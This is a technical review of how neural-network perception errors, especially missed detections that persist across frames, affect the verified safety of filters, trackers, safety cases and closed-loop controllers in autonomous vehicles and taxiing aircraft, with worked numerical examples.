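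The test vehicle was a small wheeled robot on a 2 m by 2 m floor, filmed by an overhead camera. Software reduced each image to an 8 by 8 pixel white square on a black background, which is far easier for a network to process than a street scene. The observer's error set extended 0.1 m to each side and the deviation set 0.2 m, so the planned path had to stay 0.3 m inside the boundary. A combined measure of the robot's tracking error and control effort was 27 per cent lower than with a design that assumed normally distributed noise, though that design was very sensitive to its settings.

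The solver returned a gain of about 0.98, so each estimate consists almost entirely of the latest measurement. Older measurements do little to improve a constant-gain filter's estimate when the errors in all measurements could be equally bad.

The proof requires every network error to lie in the noise set, but Niknejad and colleagues computed that set from 95 per cent of the errors on 200 test images. The robot updates its command every 0.35 seconds, so if the other 5 per cent occur at the same rate in operation, an error would fall outside the set every seven seconds on average. Their separate simulation draws noise from an unbounded Laplace distribution, and about 24 per cent of the draws fall outside the set that the observer assumes. The observer performed well in both tests, but that performance does not follow from its theorem.

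Intersecting sets makes better use of old measurements. Suppose a measurement accurate to 0.1 m puts the car between 0.40 and 0.60 m from the centre, and the next one, corrected for the car's motion, gives 0.55 to 0.75 m. If both bounds hold, the car must be between 0.55 and 0.60 m from the centre. If the network repeats an error, the intersection stops shrinking but still contains the car's true position. An empty intersection proves that an assumption has failed, whereas a constant-gain filter or a covariance can't prove this. Some failures still go undetected, because two wrong measurements can agree.

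### Frames without a certificate

Sometimes a frame has no usable bound because a verification tool times out, a monitor rejects the image or the network detects nothing. The filter can then coast, keeping its prediction without correcting it. Its error bound grows by whatever the motion model leaves out.

A filter might have an error bound of 0.15 m after a good frame, growing by 0.05 m with each missing frame. If the controller tolerates errors of up to 0.3 m, the filter can coast for three frames, with bounds of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 m. A fourth would raise the bound to 0.35 m. At 20 frames per second, the car can go without usable measurements for 0.15 seconds.

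The escape manoeuvre of van Wijk and colleagues can extend this time. The first of their two methods predicts the manoeuvre without future measurements, as a coasting filter would, so a vehicle that begins it in time does not need perception until it reaches its backup set, where the estimator must work again. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) also keeps a fallback plan ready and switches to it when a monitor raises an alarm. Its proof does not require the network to be always right, but it covers the time before the alarm only if the monitor detects every perception fault.

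### At most m bad frames in any k

Limiting consecutive misses is not always enough, because a filter may need several good frames to recover. Suppose the filter has a gain of 0.5, good measurements are accurate to 0.10 m, and unmodelled motion adds up to 0.05 m per frame. Its error bound then settles at 0.15 m, as in the example above. Three misses raise the bound to 0.30 m, but one good frame lowers it only to 0.225 m. Two more misses raise it to 0.325 m, which is over the error limit, although there were never more than three misses in a row.

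Computer engineers' rules for missed deadlines fit this case. Control programs must normally finish each calculation by a deadline, but many vehicles can tolerate an occasional late one. *SAW* (2020) describes the usual constraint, which allows at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive runs of the program. It also presents a tool that checks whether a nonlinear system stays safe indefinitely under that constraint. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) also covers constraints that limit consecutive misses or require a number of consecutive successes.

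The filter above stays within the 0.3 m limit if at most two frames in any four are bad. The worst such pattern alternates two bad frames with two good ones, and the error bound never exceeds 0.284 m. If two frames in any three can be bad, the bound passes 0.3 m at the third pair of bad frames. The filter can therefore tolerate half of its frames being bad if they are spread out, but four consecutive bad frames, less than 0.006 per cent of the 72,000 in an hour, break the limit.

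Whether a network meets such a constraint depends on how its errors are correlated from frame to frame. Suppose 1 per cent of frames are bad. If they are independent, a run of four or more occurs about once in 1,400 hours. If each bad frame has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, and 1 per cent of frames are still bad overall, such runs occur about 52 times an hour. Real detectors do miss objects for many frames at a time. In driving simulations for *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of these gaps had a much stronger effect on collisions than how often the car detected the object.

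Unlike a missed deadline, which a computer can detect, a wrong measurement can look like any other. Filters usually ignore measurements that are far from the prediction, and in this example the threshold could be 0.3 m without excluding a good frame. A single wrong measurement just inside that threshold moves the estimate by 0.15 m. The prediction may already be off by 0.20 m, so the error can reach 0.35 m, which is more than three missing frames would cause.

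Păsăreanu and colleagues' contract for a taxiing aircraft also concerns sequences, but it restricts the estimates themselves. They model the controller and the aircraft as a graph of discrete states and mark the states where the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35 degrees. They work backwards from these states to exclude every sequence of estimates that could lead to one of them. One version of the contract refers only to estimates, so a monitor can check it without knowing the true position. For example, if the aircraft starts centred and straight, this version permits any run of three different estimates that all make the controller steer straight ahead, even though two of them are wrong.

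They also derive conditions for single frames and prove that any network meeting all of them satisfies the sequence contract that refers to both true and estimated positions. Per-frame evidence is therefore sufficient in principle, but the single-frame conditions are stricter than safety requires. A practical drawback of the monitor is that, in their model, the probability that the network violates the estimates-only contract approaches 1 as the run gets longer. That model takes error rates from 11,108 images and draws each estimate from a distribution that depends only on the true state, so it leaves out errors that persist for reasons other than the true state.

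### Why trackers are harder

A filter for one known quantity changes its output gradually when a measurement changes. But when a tracker matches detections to objects, a small change in a measurement can change the match. Suppose the tracker predicts that a car is 20.0 m away, and the network returns detections at 19.4 m, which is the car, and at 20.5 m, which is another vehicle. A tracker that picks the detection nearest its prediction will pick the other vehicle. If the first detection had been at 19.51 m, it would have picked the car. With a gain of 0.5, this 11-centimetre difference moves the estimate by about half a metre, and afterwards the track may follow the wrong vehicle.

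Some trackers, including Behera and Kenley's, average all plausible detections, weighted by probability, instead of choosing one. This makes the output change more smoothly, but if two vehicles seem equally likely to be the target, the estimate lies between them, where there may be no vehicle.

Nearest-detection matching is reliable when objects are more than 2(P + V) apart, where P is the largest possible prediction error and V the largest possible detection error. An object's own detection is within P + V of its prediction, and at that spacing every other object's detection is further away. The tracker can therefore ignore detections further than P + V from the prediction, which prevents wrong matches even if the network misses the object. With predictions accurate to 2 m and detections to 1 m, the objects must be more than 6 m apart. Cars in neighbouring lanes are often only about 3.5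 m apart, and P grows with every frame in which the tracker predicts an object's position without a matching detection.

Deleting tracks causes another jump. Suppose a tracker drops an object after five missed frames and needs three detections to accept a new one. After four misses, the controller still has a slightly outdated distance to brake for. After the fifth, it has no distance until the third new detection. Even if the network detects the object again in the next frame, the third detection comes at least two frames later. At 15 m/s and 20 frames per second, the car travels at least 1.5 m between the first and third detections. Keeping tracks longer reduces the problem but makes the car brake for objects that are no longer there.

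To verify a tracker over several frames, engineers therefore have to consider which detection it picks in each one. With three candidates per frame, ten frames allow 59,049 combinations. In *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) study a system that tracks ground vehicles in aerial images with neural networks and a Kalman filter, and represent these choices as branching paths. They prove that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. After finding counterexamples, they added a monitor and several cooperating filters, which made the system more robust.

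Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, tested the same kind of system and found that the tracker absorbed some of the networks' errors but also added uncertainty that analysing the networks alone could not determine. A certificate for the detector can therefore understate the tracker's reliability in one scene and overstate it in another.

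### Before or after the filter

Engineers can place a contract on the network's output or on the filter's. If they place it on the network's output, they have to prove how the filter affects the allowed errors. Niknejad and colleagues do this, and so does *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022), which treats the network's error as a disturbance to an observer. In that paper, the network estimates only what an image can show, such as position, and the observer uses the vehicle's equations of motion to estimate the rest of the state.

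Placing the contract on the network's output suits per-frame evidence, because labelled images and certificates concern that output. Engineers can also change the filter without testing the network again. But the contract has to be stricter, since the proof has to assume the worst error in every frame. For the lane keeper with a gain of 0.5, a uniform limit of 0.3 m on the estimate becomes 0.2 m on the network's output.

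A contract placed after the filter, as in van Wijk and colleagues' method, applies to the value the controller uses and can benefit from the filter's averaging. But the filter's error depends on earlier images and the route taken. An engineer can't measure it from a single labelled image, so the evidence has to come from whole runs, as in Geng and colleagues' tests of a racing car with a particle filter. Changing the filter or the controller then requires new runs.

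For a lane keeper with a simple filter and a good model of its motion, it is practical to apply the contract to the per-frame output, before filtering. This is also the only placement where per-frame certificates can show that the contract holds without further assumptions about how errors in successive frames are related. In dense traffic, where a tracker can confuse or drop objects, the contract has to apply to the tracker's output, including whether it reports an object at all.

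## Missed detections that persist across frames in driving

A missed object has no position error for a perception contract to bound, so engineers who assess cars in traffic count misses instead. They need to know how many missed frames cause a crash, which depends on physics and the tracker, and how often that many misses occur together, which depends on how errors correlate across frames. Safety cases sometimes estimate this frequency by assuming that misses in different frames are independent. The estimate is extremely sensitive to that assumption, which recordings from real roads contradict.

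### Linking crashes to single frames

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) noticed that safety cases for self-driving cars don't connect their claims about the whole car with their claims about a network. For example, a safety case might claim that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a network recognises traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception, is meant to connect the two kinds of claim.

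The top claim limits the probability that, at a randomly chosen moment, the car is in a crash that perception errors caused. The template divides this probability among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern consists of a driving scenario and the sequences of perception errors that would make the car behave dangerously in it. In a left turn across traffic, for example, the pattern includes any series of frames in which the detector misses the oncoming car for long enough that the planner starts the turn. For each pattern,

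crash probability = exposure × sequence probability × crash rate.

Exposure is how often the scenario occurs. The sequence probability is the chance that a dangerous series of errors occurs during the scenario, and the crash rate is the chance that a crash follows. Engineers also have to show that no other series of errors could cause a crash in that scenario, and allow for scenarios that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US government catalogue of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes of light vehicles.

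Of the three factors, a better detector improves only the sequence probability. The template splits this probability again by conditions such as rain or crowding, which affect perception but not the car's dynamics. Within each condition, a formula called the linking expression converts the miss rate for single frames into the sequence probability. Testers then only have to measure single-frame miss rates, and they ignore errors that don't matter in the scenario, such as missing a parked car two lanes away. When engineers retrain the network, they measure these rates again and leave the rest of the argument as it is.

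The linking expression contains all of the argument's assumptions about error correlation. Salay and colleagues explain that this expression has to vary with the cause of the errors. If raindrops make the detector misplace an oncoming car, the errors in different frames can be independent, but if the car's reflective surface is the cause, the error persists in every frame.

### A stopped car ahead

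The case study concerns PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar (laser scanner) data. The network processes 10 frames per second, and the tracker that uses its detections drops an object after nine consecutive misses. The car is travelling at 11.11 m/s (40 km/h) towards a stopped car. It starts to brake gently, at 2.01 m/s², when it is about 35 metres away, which would bring it to rest 4 metres from the stopped car.

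If the tracker loses the stopped car, the moving car stops braking and may accelerate at up to 3.02 m/s². Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the shortest interruption that makes a crash unavoidable. It lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car. A hand calculation gives a similar result. The car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s when the interruption begins. After accelerating for 0.48 seconds, it is travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and it needs 15.4 metres to stop at its hardest braking of 2.86 m/s². The interruption must therefore last at least five frames. Since the tracker bridges the first nine misses, a crash takes at least 14 misses.

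An approach from full speed lasts at most 55 frames. Salay and colleagues treat 14 or more misses in those frames as dangerous, consecutive or not. This is cautious, because the tracker bridges most scattered misses, and even two separate runs of nine would be harmless. Their crash rate of 1 is also cautious.

They measured the frame rates on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings from Karlsruhe made in clear summer daylight. PointPillars missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 normal frames and in 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones, meaning those with more than 10 objects within 40 metres. With a margin for 99 per cent confidence, the rates p become 0.067 and 0.110. If misses are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution, so the sequence probability is at most

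the sum of (55 choose l) × p^l × (1 − p)^(55 − l) for l from 14 to 55.

This gives 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for normal scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for crowded ones. Normal scenes make up at most 97.3 per cent of the total and crowded scenes at most 4.3 per cent, so the weighted sum is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 10,000. To estimate exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart. The moving car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so about one frame in 450 ends such an approach. Multiplying this rate by the weighted sum gives a final bound of 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

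An hour has 36,000 frames, so this bound would allow one crash in about 126 hours. The case study is meant to demonstrate a method, not to show that this car is safe.

Crowded scenes contribute 89 per cent of the total, although their measured miss rate was lower, because a sample of only 67 frames needs a margin of 6.5 percentage points. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured rate, their sequence probability would fall to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, below that of normal scenes. The crowded figure is therefore not evidence that PointPillars performs poorly in crowds.

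*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the example's template and nine-plus-five count to a camera-based detector.

### The same case with persistent misses

In their conclusion, Salay and colleagues acknowledge that independence is appropriate only for "typical" cars. They write that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. They propose a separate linking expression for such cars but do not calculate one. The right-hand column below uses their published figures to calculate the extreme case, in which a detector that misses a car once misses it throughout the approach, so the chance of 14 misses equals the chance of one. This calculation does not appear in their paper.

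| | Independent misses | One miss means 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scenes | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.067 |
| Crowded scenes | 2.06 × 10⁻³ | 0.110 |
| Weighted sum | 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.070 |
| Crash bound per frame | 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Time per crash at the bound | 126 hours | 11 minutes |

The bound for normal scenes rises about 5,800-fold and the final figure about 700-fold, with no change to the detector, the tracker or the test data. Normal scenes now contribute 93 per cent of the risk instead of 11 per cent, so a team that assumed independence would work on the wrong problem.

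Shorter batches of misses can be worse than complete persistence. With a miss rate of 0.067, an approach of 55 frames contains 3.7 misses on average. If misses always came in batches of exactly 14, as many as 26 per cent of approaches could contain a batch. A bound that assumed nothing about correlation would therefore be about four times as high as the figure for complete persistence.

A real detector is unlikely to miss every car in this way, but very few such cars are enough to invalidate the calculation that assumes independent misses. If PointPillars persistently missed one stopped car in 10,000, because of an odd shape or a strange load, the weighted sum would double. A test set of 1,546 frames would probably not contain such a car.

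*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a similar failure in simulation. The perception system in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, never detected a deer at an intersection, and the car hit it. When a pedestrian of ordinary height replaced the deer, there was no collision.

### Misses as a Markov chain

A two-state Markov chain can represent the cases between full independence and full persistence. In each frame the object is either detected or missed, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. If a miss has a 0.8 chance of continuing into the next frame, gaps last five frames on average, or half a second at 10 frames per second.

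The probability of nine straight misses starting at a given frame is the chance of the first miss times the chance that it continues eight times:

0.067 × 0.8⁸ = 0.011.

If misses were independent, it would be 0.067⁹, or 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, about 400 million times smaller. The table extends this to other chains. The last column gives the chance that an approach of 55 frames contains at least 14 consecutive misses, enough to cause a crash in the stopped-car case. The overall miss rate is 6.7 per cent in every row.

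| Chance that a miss continues | Average gap | Nine misses from a given frame | 14 straight misses in an approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.067 (independent) | 1.1 frames | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| 0.8 | 5 frames | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 0.029 | 0.09 |
| 1 | whole approach | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Counting scattered misses as dangerous gives Salay and colleagues' bound a safety margin. At 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, the bound is about ten billion times the chance of 14 consecutive independent misses. But a chain with detection gaps averaging only two frames eliminates that margin, and with gaps averaging five frames, the true risk is about 3,000 times the bound.

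### How long real detectors miss objects

Measurements of gap length on real roads are scarce. The most useful figures come from *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a study by Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye. They ran PointPillars, the detector in the stopped-car case, on 1.4 hours of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Assuming that the vehicle ahead was standing still and that their own was driving at the speed limit, they found three misses that could lead to a serious or fatal collision, lasting 17 frames in total.

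The 17 missed frames fell in three gaps, so at five frames per second the average gap lasted more than a second. If each gap was unbroken, 14 of the 17 missed frames were followed by another miss, so the chance that a miss continues into the next frame is about 0.82. If the 17 misses had been scattered independently over 25,200 frames, the expected number of consecutive pairs would have been about 0.01. This is enough to reject independence for this detector, although three gaps are too few to estimate a distribution of gap lengths.

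Some missed detections last much longer. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, looked for dangerous errors in two public collections of driving recordings, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes. In one Argoverse recording, a detector called BEVFusion went about 16 seconds without reporting anything that matched a vehicle directly ahead in the same lane. In a nuScenes recording, a tracker made the opposite error, reporting an object 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds when nothing was there.

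Kaul and colleagues rate a missed object by the hardest braking that it would have required at any moment of the gap. When the other vehicle moves at a steady speed, the required braking is

(closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time)).

A car travelling at 11.11 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 2.3 m/s² to stop for a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead. If it fails to detect the vehicle for one second, it must brake at 4.0 m/s². After two seconds it must brake at 13.9 m/s², which exceeds the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the limit for emergency braking. Because the required braking rises faster the longer the gap lasts, a single two-second gap can be fatal even when ten separate gaps of 0.2 seconds are not.

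The highest demand during the 16-second gap was only 2.4 m/s², because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. Kaul and colleagues found that between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below their thresholds for being critical. They present the two long errors as illustrations and do not report how often errors of that length occur. However, a single Markov chain fitted to ordinary gaps would effectively rule out even one 16-second gap. At 10 frames per second, such a gap covers about 160 frames, and if misses continue from one frame to the next with a probability of 0.8, the chance that a gap lasts that long is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. A better model would mix at least two kinds of object, as Salay and colleagues propose for typical and unusual cars.

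*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) provides indirect evidence of persistence. It presents a monitor that uses the internal activity of CenterPoint, a lidar detector, to predict whether the detector is missing something. The monitor uses several frames in a row, whereas earlier monitors for lidar detectors processed each frame separately. In 15.25 per cent of 6,019 test frames from nuScenes, CenterPoint missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car.

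Yatbaz and colleagues measured how often the monitor ranks a randomly chosen bad frame above a randomly chosen good one, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. The monitor scored 68.6 per cent with one frame and 70.4 per cent with four. A version that had to predict misses 1.5 seconds ahead scored 68.7 per cent, close to the 69.2 per cent for a version that judged the current frame. They suggest that persistent errors may partly explain why the scores are so close, since a monitor that recognises a present miss can predict a future one if misses last.

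The monitor is still too weak to compensate for the detector's errors. When it catches 95 per cent of the bad frames, it also raises false alarms in 76 per cent of the good ones, so a car that slowed down at every alarm would drive slowly most of the time.

### Injecting misses into driving software

Recordings show how long detection gaps last but not what a car would have done during them, because the detector's output wasn't controlling the car. To find out, researchers run real planning software in a simulator and replace its perception with a perception error model, a program that takes the true positions of all objects and returns a list with realistic mistakes. The simulator then doesn't have to generate camera images or laser scans, which would take a lot of computing power.

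*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* tests Apollo 3.5 in simulation with missed detections that persist across frames. The simulated car follows another vehicle along a straight road to a red light, with the leader driving at 7, 10 or 15 m/s. A two-state Markov chain determines when the leader disappears from Apollo's list of objects. The experiments vary the share of time in which Apollo can see the leader and the average time between switches, up to 10 seconds, with at least 30 runs per combination.

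The share of runs without a collision rose with detection frequency up to about 75 per cent, then levelled off. The length of the longest gap between detections mattered much more. Even when Apollo rarely detected the leader, it could avoid a collision as long as the gaps were short. At 15 m/s, a car that detects its leader 90 per cent of the time but loses it for two seconds at a stretch would travel 30 metres without detecting it.

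In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car. Apollo detected the pedestrian in every frame, but its tracker sometimes lost the earlier detections and treated the pedestrian as new. As the chance of losing them approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that their paths would cross, and did not brake. The team compares this to the March 2018 crash in which an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Brief interruptions were dangerous here but harmless when the car was behind another vehicle, so the right limit on gap length may depend on the scenario.

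In the pedestrian tests, adding random noise to the pedestrian's position hardly changed the car's safety, even with a standard deviation of up to 12 per cent of the distance and 1.5 degrees of direction. But the noise was independent in each frame, so the result doesn't apply to a detector that places a pedestrian a metre too far to the left for several seconds. When the pedestrian stood still in the road, Apollo failed even with exact positions, which points to a weakness in its planning.

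A later simulation, in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), found a much shorter critical gap. When a lead vehicle on a highway disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. At 10 frames per second, 0.4 seconds is four frames, which the tracker in the stopped-car case would have bridged easily. How many misses a car can tolerate without crashing depends on its speed and on the software behind the detector.

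The gaps in these experiments were artificial. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted the Markov chains to real data instead. They ran Apollo's perception software on 1,000 nuScenes recordings and compared its output with the labels. They divided the area around the car into sectors of 30 degrees and rings of 10 metres, and estimated a separate chain for each cell at each of four levels of occlusion. For cells with few observations, they also drew on neighbouring cells. They built one model for a camera, one for lidar, and one for a combination of camera, lidar and radar. They then ran Apollo 5.0 with each model 500 times in each of three scenarios.

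| Scenario | Runs within 1 m of the obstacle, camera | Same, lidar or all sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 99.2% | 0% |
| Following a vehicle | 61.6% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% |

Apollo detected the pedestrian about as often with the camera model as with the other two, so the detection rate alone would have made the three systems look equally safe. Apollo failed with the camera model because the position errors were too large for it to predict the collision.

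The zeros for lidar deserve some caution. The nuScenes labels come only twice a second, so the fitted chains can't represent anything that happens between labels. In the model, the chance of a miss depends on an object's position and visibility but not its appearance, so an unusual vehicle that real lidar persistently misses is no more likely to be missed repeatedly than any other. The model also draws position errors independently at each step and never adds objects that aren't there. *EMPERROR* (2024) describes a learned error model that accounts for the rest of the scene and can reproduce phantom and duplicate detections, which makes it better suited to finding a planner's weak points.

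Markov chains also allow proofs of stability. Yan and colleagues model misses as a continuous-time Markov chain and give a stability condition that limits the average squared tracking error. In their cruise-control tests, misses ended at a rate of 4 per second, so they lasted a quarter of a second on average. They began at a rate of 0.5 per second in good conditions and 3 per second in bad ones, so the car could not measure its distance to the car ahead 11 and 43 per cent of the time, respectively.

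One study compared a controller designed for frequent missed detections with three common alternatives, over 500 runs each. All four kept the car stable in good conditions. In bad conditions, with a leader whose speed kept changing, only the controller designed for misses kept the car stable, and collisions occurred with the others. This shows that a controller designed for frequent misses can tolerate far more of them.

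But the two conditions differ only in how often misses begin. Yan and colleagues kept the average length of a miss at a quarter of a second, although length mattered most in the Apollo experiments. In their model, 1.8 per cent of misses last more than one second, and a miss almost never lasts 16 seconds. The controller also still receives a noisy measurement of the leader's relative speed during a miss. A car that has lost its leader altogether has no such measurement, and Yan and colleagues justify the assumption by supposing that the leader drives at a constant speed.

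### Requirements in writing

Developers have to turn such findings into numbers that a perception team can test against. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found that safety standards give them little help. The main standard for electronic systems in cars, ISO 26262, assumes that engineers can specify a component completely, which they can't do for perception. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to report how often perception misses objects and how often it detects ones that aren't there, but it doesn't prescribe specific tests. Developers therefore derive their own limits in quite different ways.

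Some researchers start from the behaviour they want from the car. Gauerhof and colleagues (2020) began with the requirement that a car stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Salay and colleagues report that the analysis of this requirement led to several limits for the detector, including that it locate a pedestrian to within 50 centimetres. They find the example compelling but note that it provides no general method for deriving such limits from the desired behaviour.

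*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, adapts these requirements to its own operational design domain and keeps the 50-centimetre limit. It also sets separate limits on missed detections in single frames and in sequences. The detector may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at 10 per second, it must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.

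The sequence rule is stricter than it looks. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 7 per cent of pedestrians would satisfy the rule in only 96 per cent of sequences. To comply, it would need a miss rate of about 3.3 per cent, or 1 per cent if every miss lasted for the whole half second. The rule still permits the most dangerous pattern, in which a detector never detects one pedestrian in a hundred but always detects the others. Preventing this would require a limit on the number of consecutive misses for each pedestrian.

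Error limits can also come from geometry. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) designed a monitor to detect position errors of about 1 metre and speed errors of about 3 m/s. They describe the position error as half the width of a lane, enough to put a vehicle in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. (Half of a 3.5-metre lane would be 1.75 metres, so the 1-metre limit is somewhat strict.) The speed error is roughly the difference between a standing pedestrian and a moving one. They think no universal limit can be set because the tolerable error depends on the situation, which is also why perception contracts vary with the vehicle's state.

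The analysis shows why persistent errors are harder to catch. A sudden jump in an object's measured speed implies an impossible acceleration, so the monitor can reject it. But if the speed is wrong by the same amount in every frame, the implied acceleration is zero, and the monitor has to detect that the object isn't where that speed would have taken it.

Oboril and colleagues derive a limit on severe missed detections from accident statistics. In 2019, vehicles on German motorways drove 252.8 billion kilometres and had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries, about one per 130,000 hours at 100 km/h. From drone recordings of motorway traffic, they calculate that a car spends about 20 per cent of its time in situations where missing the vehicle ahead could cause a crash. To keep severe crashes to one per million hours, perception may therefore make at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per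 hour, or one per 200,000 hours.

That number is hard to interpret without a definition of a single miss. Oboril and colleagues count every missed frame as a new miss. From the 17 missed frames in the Lyft recordings, they estimate one severe crash every 25 minutes for PointPillars under their worst-case assumptions. Counting the three gaps instead would lengthen the interval to about 2.4 hours. They acknowledge that their model treats one gap of 500 frames like 100 gaps of five, although the two differ greatly in practice, and they plan to include duration in later work.

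*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to the component failures that could cause it, to determine how often a sign-recognition component may fail to confirm a sign. The component confirms a sign once the detector has found it in enough images. A binomial formula converts the permitted failure rate into a requirement for the detector. Like the stopped-car calculation, the formula treats the images as independent trials. Suppose six detections in ten images are enough to confirm a sign, and the detector misses it in 6.7 per cent of images. The system would overlook about one sign in 3,900 if the misses were independent, but one in 15 if the detector missed the same signs in every image.

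## Verifying perception and control together over many frames

The stopped-car calculation depends on an assumption about how misses in different frames are related. Engineers can avoid this assumption if they verify the camera, the network, the controller and the vehicle's motion as one system, frame by frame. They then need no contract between perception and control, because the verification computes each state of the vehicle directly from the previous one.

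Since no formula gives a real camera's image for a state, engineers replace the camera with an image model, a program that takes a state and returns an image. Joined to the perception network and the controller, the image model forms one large network that takes, for example, an offset and a heading and returns a steering command. Verification tools can handle this network because it has only a few inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The basic method has four steps:

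1. Divide the possible states into cells.
2. For each cell, compute the range of commands that the combined network can produce from any state in the cell and any image the model can generate there.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every state the vehicle can reach by the next image, and mark all the cells that contain such a state.
4. Repeat from the marked cells until an unsafe cell is marked, the time limit is reached or the set of cells stops changing.

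If the set stops changing without containing an unsafe cell, it is an invariant, and the proof covers a run of any length.

### Learned and geometric image models

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this method to an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera on its wing. Their image model came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to generate images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The generator takes the aircraft's position across the runway, its heading and two latent variables, which are random numbers that account for differences between images from the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. They trained the GAN on 10,000 flight simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels.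 The original generator didn't suit the verification tool, so they trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the generator.

They used 16,384 cells to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever it starts across the runway's width, if its initial heading error is reasonably small. For heading errors of up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks towards the centreline and stops changing after 16 seconds.

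The proof covers every image the generator can produce, which depends partly on the range of latent variables the researchers choose. Katz and colleagues left out the most extreme values because they often produced images with visible flaws. To judge the generator, they searched for the closest image it could produce to each training image, and found that one version seemed to leave out the centreline dashes. Researchers can use this measure to rank generators, but it doesn't establish that a proof about generated images holds for the real camera.

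Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, used the pinhole camera formula instead of training an image model, as does later work on certified pose estimation. They wrote the camera as a neural network with weights set by hand. Perspective involves dividing by distance, which such a network can't do exactly, so they described the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image. The network then only has to compute whether a line crosses any of the four sides of each pixel. This takes 68 neurons per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for two lines in a 16 by 16 black-and-white image, while the controller has only two layers of 128 neurons.

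Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the states into 4,096 regions and calculated how far the command could differ from the one at a region's centre without making the aircraft unsafe within 20 steps, or two seconds. A verification tool then checked that the network stayed within this limit. The check took 76 seconds per region on average, so all the regions would take about three and a half days. They report times for 100 random regions and for regions 1 to 500, and conclude that the network is safe. The requirement was modest, because the aircraft only had to avoid one dangerous combination of distance, altitude and pitch. The camera model also leaves out noise.

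### Why reachable sets grow too large

Computed reachable sets usually include some states that the vehicle can't reach. In the hand-worked lane keeper, suppose the car is 0.2 to 0.4 m left of the centre, perception is perfect and there is no wind. The controller halves the offset, so the next offset is between 0.1 and 0.2 m. A tool might instead compute the range of corrections, 0.1 to 0.2 m, and subtract it from the range of offsets to get 0 to 0.3 m. This range is too wide because it includes the case where a car at 0.4 m receives the correction meant for a car at 0.2 m. The width has grown from 0.2 to 0.3 m when it should have shrunk to 0.1 m. If it grew by half at every step, the set would be more than 11 m wide after ten steps.

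Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this one-step error. They reduce it by analysing the equations of motion together with the networks, so that each command stays linked to the state that caused it. Rounding the result up to whole cells causes a second kind of error, which they call multi-step error. To reduce it, they unroll the loop by joining copies of the whole system for two or three steps into one network, and they round only at the end.

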